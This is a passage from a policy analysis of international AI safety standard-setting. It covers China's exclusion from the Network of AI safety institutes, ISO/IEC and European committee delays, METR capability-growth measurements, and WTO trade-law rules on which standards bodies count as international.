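- the company releases it as part of work on a standard;
- the participants intend to publish that standard.

The 2022 exemption did not override separate controls on particular users and uses, and BIS had placed more than 400 additional entities under such controls since June 2020. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of some meetings unless BIS went further. On 18 July 2024 (*Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants*, 2024), BIS removed qualifying releases from the scope of the export regulations altogether.

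Rivalry clearly kept some Americans quiet in standards bodies. But the best-documented problems concerned 5G telecommunications, and in 2022 BIS was still asking whether the exemption was wide enough for AI. The US government also spent four years trying to get American companies back into these bodies, arguing that losing influence over standards would threaten national security more than releasing some low-level technology would. These officials saw competition with China as a reason to take part in open standards bodies.

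Under the 2024 rule, an American expert could probably discuss a public reporting format with a listed Chinese laboratory, but a secret set of biological safety-test questions would fail the publication condition. The exemption depends on the activity and doesn't name organisations, so it might cover public guidance from the Network of AI safety institutes as well as an ISO/IEC draft. If so, export law gives Americans little reason to prefer the Network for documents they mean to publish.

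### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) quotes the signatories' promise to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes at the same summit. This counts against the rivalry explanation, because a government trying to avoid working with China is unlikely to have launched its institute at a summit to which it had invited Chinese officials.

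American officials seem to have been warier. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* mentions reports that some of them opposed China's presence at Bletchley. The two governments still held talks on AI risk in May 2024. Later that month, China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement that led to the Network.

The organisers had not invited China as a member when the Network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina reports that individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings. Observers disagreed about whether the founders had excluded China or China had no suitable body to send.

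There is good evidence that China was not ready. It had not designated a national institute, and Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body competing for the role. Elmgren and Guest add that following a British and American model may have embarrassed a government that wanted to lead AI governance itself. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, had publicly called for a Chinese institute in July, but China still had none four months later.

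However, the founders invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes either, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. The lack of an institute or a signature therefore doesn't fully explain why the founders did not invite China. They may have wanted a single official contact, which China could not yet offer, but political alignment seems a more likely reason.

Expertise doesn't explain well who was invited to the Network. Kenya had no company building frontier models, while China had several, along with government-linked laboratories that tested for severe risks. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes one of these laboratories' benchmarks, SALAD-Bench, which includes questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Secrecy doesn't explain the invitations well either, because the Network's first joint test used public benchmarks and a model that anyone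 could download.

The two accounts of China's absence may also be connected, because expecting to be shut out could have helped to make China unready. Elmgren and Guest suggest that Beijing had less reason to create an institute if it thought the Americans would block it from the Network, since a public refusal would have been humiliating. This is speculation, and DigiChina concluded three months later that the full story was still unclear.

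### China presents its own institute

In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the safety institutes. The fullest account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Its main job is to represent China abroad. It had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

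CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself, though some of its member organisations do. Its official status is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support, without naming a ministry. Singer and colleagues think this support came mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions, but that several of the scientists involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

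The proposals that CnAISDA circulated in Paris supported work in both universal and smaller venues. They put the United Nations at the centre of consultations and called for safety institutes to share their best practices. They also called for warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and for cooperation among standards organisations. According to Singer and colleagues, the proposals showed that Beijing was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the venue it usually prefers.

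China has had a body it could send to the Network, CnAISDA, since early 2025, but China is still not a member. This weakens the claim that it was absent only because it was not ready. CnAISDA's unclear relationship with the government is a better reason for leaving it out than its loose structure, since Canada and France are members even though they also divided the role among existing organisations.

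India isn't one of the Network's ten members either, although it announced its own institute in January 2025 and has since joined an American-led technology coalition. Kenya was to be the last member for the time being, so China may have stayed outside after 2025 partly because the Network wasn't admitting anyone.

Some members of the Network have dealt with Chinese organisations separately. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The British institute met its local counterpart in Beijing in October 2024. Resistance to such contact seems stronger in Washington, where policymakers worried that technical cooperation could improve China's military capabilities and some legislators wanted to restrict joint AI research. BAAI is also on the Entity List, which would complicate any American work with CnAISDA.

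### What the US institute became

The American government made rivalry an explicit part of its AI institute's work on 3 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce issued its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The statement turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it six tasks, two of them largely about foreign systems. One is to assess the capabilities of "adversary" AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The other is to look for security flaws and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' models, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to control or get into a system.

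Another task is to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". This is explicit evidence of a competitive motive, but it is hard to reconcile with a retreat from ISO/IEC, since a country can hardly dominate international standards by staying away from the bodies that write them. The United States could instead try to spread its own methods through allied venues until other countries followed them. The U.S. Department of Commerce did not say which route it intended.

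Much of the statement had little to do with China. Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, an attack on the previous administration's approach. The CAISI task that mentions standards also includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and the European Union seems a more obvious target for that than China. Domestic politics explains the change of name better than rivalry does. Britain had made a similar change under a different government, replacing "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name.

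The statement also came late, in June 2025, when the American institute had existed for well over a year and the Network had completed its pilot and published a second test. Lutnick's tasks show what the Trump administration wanted from the institute, but they are weak evidence of why the Biden administration created it. Rivalry may have helped the institute survive, because assessing Chinese models gave it a purpose the new administration valued.

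### The Pax Silica declaration

By late 2026 the United States was also organising its partners around the security of AI supply chains. Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by June 2026, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

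The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full, commits them to protect sensitive technology that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage. It also commits them to protect the infrastructure AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, energy and communications networks. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on "SI [super intelligence] security and resilience".

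The pact's text never mentions China, but Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* reported that the signatories had China in mind. A source in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* denied that the coalition aimed to exclude any particular country. That denial is hard to accept entirely, because the partners signed days before President Trump met Xi Jinping and promised joint action against economic coercion and "non-market policies", both common American complaints about China.

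China objected to the AI supply-chain security framework that the United States formed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not divide along ideological lines or form closed "small circles", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Her reply shows how China wants others to see American coalitions, but it doesn't establish why the earlier safety venues arose.

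Pax Silica can't have led to the creation of venues that are two or three years older than it is. Six of its ten signatories are also in the Network, but India, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates are not, and the Network members Canada, France, Kenya and the European Union did not sign in November. The declaration doesn't cover how to test a model. The working group on security could eventually take up the protection of model weights, since stolen weights might well count as sensitive technology. That would bring frontier standards into a forum that its founders openly based on economic security and trusted partners, and rivalry with China would then explain much more of the move away from ISO/IEC than it does now.

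### Contacts with China that continued

ANSI still runs SC 42's secretariat, so rivalry with China has not driven the United States out of ISO/IEC. Rivalry could still matter, because the United States may be keeping the secretariat partly to stop China from getting it.

The European evidence is more telling. In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His committee also held talks with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. The two sides discussed possible cooperation on governance, testing and methods for writing standards, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European bodies to which his committee belongs. The European Union is a member of the Network, yet European standards experts were strengthening their ties with China. The announcement reports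 no agreement or joint document, so the talks may have produced little. But they would be surprising if allied governments had all decided to keep standards work away from China.

The United States has also been talking to China. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they would also discuss how to share methods for testing advanced AI, according to VOA (2026), although the incident channel was not yet working. At their summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States had tightened China's access to advanced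 chips days earlier.

In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. These contacts are therefore weak evidence that rivalry has eased, but they show that a government can compete with China over chips and still see a use for shared safety tests.

### Invitations and origins

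Most of the frontier work would probably have begun in companies and specialist institutes even if China had never joined ISO/IEC. SC 42 would still have been slow, most of its delegates would still have had no access to unreleased models, and its drafts would still have been the wrong place for dangerous test questions. Anthropic would still have had to decide in 2023 when its own models were too dangerous to release.

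If China had been an American ally in 2024, with the same companies, laboratories and delay in naming an institute, the founders of the Network would very probably have invited it, as they invited Kenya and Australia. Rivalry is therefore a good explanation of who gets into the venues where frontier safety practice develops, especially when Washington has a say in the invitations, but a much weaker explanation of why those venues exist.

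This judgement is firmer for the companies than for the governments. Developers had practical reasons to start before any standards body was ready, and their first policies came out before the Bletchley summit. The governments could have created institutes for technical reasons and still have been pleased that China would not be a member. The invitation records might settle that, but the founders have not publicly explained how they chose whom to invite.

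## Are allied venues faster and technically deeper than ISO/IEC?

Allied venues usually publish sooner than ISO/IEC, but they also publish different kinds of documents. Dozens of countries can vote on an ISO/IEC standard, while a company can adopt a safety framework without anyone else's approval.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, took just under 40 months to develop. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates the first stage to August 2020, the draft to November 2022 and publication to December 2023. SC 42's closest current project to frontier testing is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a specification for testing models that generate text. Voting on the proposal for this project closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a catalogue entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. A year later, ISO still listed the project at its first registered stage, although a working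 group had prepared a draft.

| Product | Start | Published | Time | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | August 2020 | December 2023 | 40 months | National bodies, by vote |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Vote on proposal closed June 2025 | Not by June 2026 | Over 12 months | National bodies, by vote |
| Network pilot test | Seoul statement, May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 months | Three institutes |
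| Network guidance | First meeting, November 2024 | July 2026 | 20 months | Ten members |
| FMF report on thresholds | First brief, February 2025 | June 2025 | 4 months | Member companies |
| Company frameworks | Seoul promises, May 2024 | More than a dozen by June 2025 | Up to 13 months | Each company |

The shortest times are the least reliable, because FMF members must have started work before their first brief and Anthropic had a framework eight months before the Seoul summit.

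The Network took much longer to produce a document than to run a test. Its guidance took 20 months from the first meeting, within the 18 to 36 months that Roberts and Ziosi report for ISO standards. Members were also running other exercises during that time. With a NIST draft to build on, they needed only seven months after their December 2025 meeting in San Diego to finish the guidance.

### How much can change in 36 months?

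METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. METR's earlier chart showed task length doubling roughly every four months, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

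If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 512 (nine doublings) over a 36-month project. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a country proposed the standard, the best model at publication could do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. Doubling every 3.6 months would give ten doublings, a factor of 1,024. The Network's 20 months would allow five doublings at four months each, a factor of 32, so its guidance could also become outdated.

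The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the length doubled every eight months, it would grow only about 23-fold over 36 months. Individual measurements are also very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress if the length doubles every four months.

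METR mostly uses well-defined tasks with easily checked answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time. That length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

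Even if the factor of 512 is correct, a management standard doesn't become less useful in proportion. A developer that in 2023 gave someone the authority to stop a launch still needs someone in that role, however long a task its newest model can complete. The standard may need changes if agents take over some of the safety work.

The calculation fits a capability test better. If the hardest tasks in a test are 16 times as long as the best model can manage, the test can measure the strongest models properly for only four more doublings, or 16 months. A committee that fixed those tasks at the start of a 36-month project would publish them 20 months too late. METR had a similar problem when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks, and its November update added much longer ones.

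The biological test described earlier might become outdated at a different rate, since it measures help to a novice rather than the length of a task. METR's doubling time is therefore a poor basis for setting the test's expiry date. The test's questions would still need checking against each new generation of models, and an ISO/IEC project lasts longer than many model generations.

### A slow committee without China

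If China's presence were the main cause of delay, a committee without China should be faster. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which is writing the standards for the EU's AI Act, is a partial test. Its parent organisations are made up of the national standards bodies of 34 European countries (Euronews, 2025), and China has no vote.

JTC 21 was late anyway. In May 2023, the European Commission requested the standards by April 2025, a deadline it later moved to August 2026. By September 2025, the committee's secretariat expected to deliver the first ones in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). If they arrive in the fourth quarter, they will have taken 41 to 43 months from the request, slightly longer than ISO/IEC 42001 took with China on the committee.

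The secretariat blamed the technical complexity of the work, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down. The committee was also very large, with more than 300 experts from 24 countries at its May 2025 meeting and over 1,000 more in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* also describes arguments among members about working methods and who could take part, and none of these causes involves China.

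JTC 21 may even be quick for a European standards body. A European standard takes six years on average, according to the Commission, which wants to cut this to four (Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*). But the law set a date for the rules on high-risk AI to apply, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said that the Commission was delaying them so that standards and guidelines would be ready first (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028.

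JTC 21 is an imperfect comparison because it covers high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement, rather than frontier models. Its standards also carry legal weight, so companies have more reason to fight over the wording than they would with voluntary guidance. It's also unknown whether the work would have taken even longer if China had taken part. Still, the case shows that excluding China doesn't make a large committee fast. China can't block an ISO/IEC draft without help from many other countries, so removing its vote might not save much time.

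In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up standards development by reducing the number of people drafting. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also dropped the final vote for any draft that passed its public enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

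### Who has the models, the computers and the staff?

| Venue | Access to unreleased models | Staff and resources | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | None of its own | Experts appointed mainly by national bodies | None; it writes methods for others |
| The Network | Some members have it | Members' own staff and computers | Three joint exercises on openly available models |
| UK AISI | By agreement with developers | Started with over 100 staff and £50 million a year | Regular tests, including simulated cyberattacks |
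| CAISI | By agreement with five developers | Evaluators from across government can join | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| FMF | Members have their own models | $3 million revenue in 2025 | Members fund question sets |
| METR | By agreement with developers | About 30 staff and free computing credits | Task length and reviews inside companies |

The deepest work happens inside developers and a few specialist organisations. METR, for example, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to information on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It published its report on 5 November, 12 weeks after it started, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An ISO/IEC ballot on a new proposal can alone take 12 weeks.

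The Network as a whole has much less technical depth than its best-equipped members. Its three joint exercises used models that anyone could download, so a Chinese laboratory could have run the same exercises.

The documents differ less than the institutions behind them. The proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 describes a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" without figures such as a minimum number of prompts, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, a page from the British standards body BSI. The Network's guidance is more exact about how to divide test questions and what to record. But the SC 42 project covers red-teaming, which the Network left out of its first document. The risks in the SC 42 proposal are mostly ordinary product problems, such as made-up answers, bias and leaks of sensitive data.

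### Could institute experts work in SC 42?

Defenders of ISO/IEC can argue that its lack of expertise is easy to fix. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* explains that an AI safety institute could advise its national standards body and have one of its experts nominated to an SC 42 working group. The paper found in 2024 that institutes had mostly stayed out of this work.

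Singapore's role shows that institute experience can reach the committee. Singapore, a member of the Network, is leading the 42119-8 project, whose proposal refers to the Network's first two joint tests and to UK AISI's Inspect software. When SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026, the hosts expected more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including the US and Chinese bodies (Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026)).

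Nominating experts gives a committee much of the knowledge it lacks. Someone who has tested ten models knows which instructions evaluators misread, and can put that into a standard without revealing anything about any one model. Access is harder to transfer, because the expert may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer or done the work in a classified setting, and so couldn't show the committee the results behind a proposed rule. Other members would then have to trust the expert or run their own tests on weaker models.

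Nominating experts to SC 42 would not make the process much faster either. A good first draft could save months of writing, but it would still have to go through comments and ballots. Each expert an institute sends also has less time for testing, which matters for an institute with a small team.

### What haste costs

Fast work can produce unstable tests. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that could do 24-hour tasks, METR's best estimate would exempt this one, but the upper end of the interval would not. A committee that spent another year comparing results between laboratories might narrow the interval, though by then developers would have replaced the model.

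Revision also causes problems. When testers add harder tasks, they may have to retest older models before they can compare scores. Auditors have to learn the new method, and a developer can't easily tell whether its score changed because of the model or the test. Within five months, the FMF changed its account of what a threshold does, which is manageable for advice but would be awkward in a contract or a law.

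Small groups also tend to get less outside review. BSI let anyone with a free account read and comment on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 until 2 January 2023, almost a year before SC 42 published the standard. METR produced its report on Anthropic much faster, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said the company had cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't properly check that estimate without the missing evidence.

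The European shortcut involved a similar sacrifice. When JTC 21 skips the final vote, it will hold comments from the public enquiry for the next version, so it could publish a standard with faults that commenters have already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards were being developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

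### Size, expertise, access and alignment

Allied venues tend to be small, expert, well connected to developers and politically aligned, so people can easily credit political alignment with benefits that come from small size, expertise and ties to developers.

The number of parties that must agree seems to affect speed the most. JTC 21 was politically aligned but not small, and it was slow. The 42119-8 project has experienced leaders but needs a large committee's approval, and it was still an early draft after a year. Simply having many participants is less of a problem. Nearly a thousand commented on the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but independent experts wrote it in about ten months.

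Expertise and access matter more for technical depth than political alignment does. METR has both, with a small staff and no membership in any government alliance. Political alignment can still affect access, because American developers would probably refuse a Chinese evaluator the access they gave METR, and governments share classified tests with few others. It may also prevent some arguments about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, but it seems less useful for settling technical questions, such as how to count a model's correct answers.

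*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* predicted that a group of like-minded countries would respond quickly, a group that included China as well would respond at medium speed, and ISO/IEC would respond slowly. It also predicted that both smaller groups would have high expertise. There is still no good example of a small expert group that includes China and publishes its timetable. The Network could create one with fairly few resources by repeating its pilot with a Chinese laboratory.

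## What do standards lose when some states had no part in them?

A safety standard written without China, India and most of Africa can be technically sound, but it has weaker standing in trade law than one from an open body. The governments left out also have less reason to follow it when doing so is burdensome. It may also fail to address problems that outsiders would have noticed.

### What makes a standard legitimate?

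A standard is legitimate to the extent that people accept it as a rule they should follow, even when they dislike what it requires. Participation, fair procedure and good results can help produce that acceptance, but none guarantees it.

Suppose the Network agreed on the biological test described earlier, with a threshold for release, and Indonesia had no part in the work. Indonesia's government might accept the test because it worked well, or because the Network had published a draft and answered Indonesian comments. But it might reject even an excellent test because ten other governments had decided how much risk Indonesians should live with. Taking part wouldn't guarantee Indonesia's acceptance either, since it could attend every meeting and find that nobody acted on its objections.

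| Venue | Participation | Procedure | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members | Agreement without binding votes | Useful guidance on automated tests, little on severe risks |
| SAFA | Three companies so far; membership undecided | Undecided, with no government oversight planned | None |
| SC 42 | Open to every national standards body | Published rules, ballots and appeals | General AI standards, few on frontier risks |

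SAFA would start with the weakest claim to legitimacy, because governments would not oversee it. Good results might eventually win people over, but SAFA would first need a record of tests that outsiders could check.

SC 42 has the best procedure of the three, but fewer countries take part than its rules allow. In 2025 it had 48 participating members, a little over a quarter of ISO's national bodies. Experts usually need an employer to pay for their time and travel, which favours large companies over universities, charities and poor governments. A national body is supposed to balance these interests within its country, but one with few experts may have to rely on whichever company volunteers.

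The Network has at least one advantage over SC 42 here, because its guidance is free to read, while most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall. Kenya's membership also gives it some experience from a poorer country. But gaps in participation can affect results. For example, a partner in Hong Kong could probably have caught the problem with Canada's Cantonese test early.

### What trade law requires

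The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives international standards a legal force that other voluntary documents lack. Under Article 2.4, a government must base mandatory technical rules for a product on a relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, rules that follow an international standard are presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

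If Brazil required a biological safety test for imported AI products, and ISO/IEC had published a suitable standard, Brazil would normally have to base its rule on that standard. If the only available standard came from a body that didn't count as international, Brazil could copy it, change it or ignore it. Governments also have some freedom over which international standard to use and how. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) reports that this freedom has caused tension in WTO committees, negotiations and disputes.

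The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it, on which every member sits, agreed on six principles for developing international standards:

1. Transparency: the body tells others what it is working on.
2. Openness: relevant bodies from all WTO members can join without discrimination.
3. Impartiality and consensus: everyone has a meaningful chance to contribute, and the process doesn't favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
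4. Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets a real need.
5. Coherence: standards bodies avoid contradicting each other.
6. Development: the body takes account of the obstacles that poorer countries face in taking part.

Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, concludes that a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, regardless of which body issues it. On that reading, a new AI venue could produce international standards without belonging to ISO or the IEC, provided its process was open.

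### The tuna case

The leading case on openness is *US – Tuna II*, in which Mexico challenged American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. The rules denied the label to tuna caught by chasing dolphins and surrounding them with nets, as some crews do in the eastern Pacific. A rival label, from the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), allowed this method as long as no dolphins died. Crowley and Howse, in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, describe the AIDCP as a regional intergovernmental regime for protecting dolphins. Mexico argued that the AIDCP's rules were an international standard and that the United States should have used them.

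The WTO panel that first heard the case agreed that the AIDCP was an international standards body, but found that Mexico hadn't shown the AIDCP's standard would achieve what the United States wanted. The United States therefore won on this claim, but it still appealed the panel's view of the AIDCP, arguing that a body isn't open if countries can join only by invitation. Mexico replied that the invitation was a "formality".

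In May 2012 the WTO Appellate Body agreed with the United States that the AIDCP was not an international standards body. It held that such a body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage of a standard's development. Entry rules that disadvantage some members, on paper or in practice, count against a body's openness. A body that requires an invitation can still be open, but only if the invitation follows automatically once a country says it wants to join. The AIDCP failed this test because its existing members decided by consensus whom to invite. The United States still lost the wider dispute because the Appellate Body found its labelling rules discriminatory.

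The ruling's stated reason for being so strict is that an international standard creates duties for every WTO member, including those that had no part in it, so approval from the countries that wrote it may not be enough. The European Union had argued in the same case that recognition gives such standards "the necessary legitimacy" for these far-reaching effects.

The academic commentary *Tuna* (2012) points out that the WTO itself would fail this test, because existing members must agree before a new one can join. It calls it curious that the requirements for a voluntary standard are in many ways stricter than those for a treaty. The difference seems defensible, though, because a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it.

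### Would an invitation-only AI venue pass?

The Network would probably fail the test, because its founders chose whom to invite, and they included Kenya but not China or India. Admitting China or India now wouldn't turn the existing guidance into an international standard, since the Network wasn't open when its members wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum is even further from qualifying, because its members are companies. SC 42 should meet the openness requirement, since any national body can join. The ruling concerned the rules for joining, so it is harder to apply to travel costs and low attendance.

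Failing the test wouldn't make the Network's guidance unlawful. Canada or the European Union could still write it into law, but they would have to defend the law without the presumption in Article 2.5, and China would have no duty to use the guidance in its own rules. The United States would have trouble arguing that an invitation-only AI venue is open after persuading the Appellate Body that an invitation-only body was not.

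The tuna case is more useful for its careful account of what "open" means than for predicting a lawsuit over AI tests. The agreement covers products and how they are made, but a model that customers use over the internet may legally be a service. The duty in Article 2.4 applies only when a government writes mandatory rules, and most frontier safety standards are voluntary. A government could also claim that an ISO/IEC standard was too weak to protect national security, which the agreement recognises as a legitimate aim. Enforcement has also weakened because the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

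### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile set up its own international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, as The Business Times' opinion piece *Waico* notes. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

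WAICO is legally independent of the United Nations, though its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Most of its planned work involves spreading AI. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists exchanging technology, aligning national strategies, joint research and education, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. At the Shanghai conference where WAICO was launched, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. He also promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

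WAICO is a rival institution in some respects, but it does not appear to have issued any technical standard or developed its own method for testing frontier models yet. In November it was still preparing to begin full operations.

### Two appeals for wider cooperation

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission supported it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outside experts to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also wanted UN members to consider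 a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds.

The statement isn't binding and doesn't say what the thresholds should be. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. But Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission did, so at least half of the Network's ten members want to explore a wider body. They may have seen a wider body as an addition to the Network, but they evidently didn't think the existing venues were enough.

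The Paris call of 9 November gives the Network a larger role. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They say the Network can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and nine companies. The American and Chinese governments were absent again.

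The Paris text offers other countries access to evaluation results but not seats in the Network. Senegal's government could benefit a great deal from a shared library of test results, but it would have no say in which dangers the tests covered or what counted as a pass. The text also calls for safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, which leaves each state free to choose its own.

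Some countries take part in both camps. Kenya belongs to the Network, signed the September statement and is on the list of WAICO founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Supercar Blondie is an unusual source for diplomatic news, but its list matches the regional totals Reuters gave. Kazakhstan and South Africa also helped to found WAICO and supported the September statement, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). For a country without a frontier developer, joining several bodies is an easy way to get training, information and some influence.

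### Would China have built its own bodies anyway?

Critics of allied venues say that states with no say in one set of standards will write a rival set. WAICO's timing fits this account. China proposed it about eight months after the Network held its first meeting, with no Chinese member, and five months after presenting CnAISDA as its counterpart to the safety institutes.

But China's plans are older than the Network. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He was speaking at a Chinese ceremony, so some of this may have been courtesy, but the dates support him. WAICO also gives China things that a seat in the Network wouldn't, such as a headquarters in Shanghai and a way to promote its technology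 abroad. American restrictions on Chinese technology companies began before 2023, so exclusion from technology is a plausible motive for the original plan, but that is little evidence about the effect of the Network in particular.

China would probably have founded something like WAICO even if the Network had admitted it. Exclusion may have mattered more in helping WAICO recruit other countries. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that argument is more persuasive when the main testing network has ten members and isn't admitting more. Kenya's case shows that a country with a seat in the Network may still join WAICO, but one case isn't enough to tell how many others would have done so.

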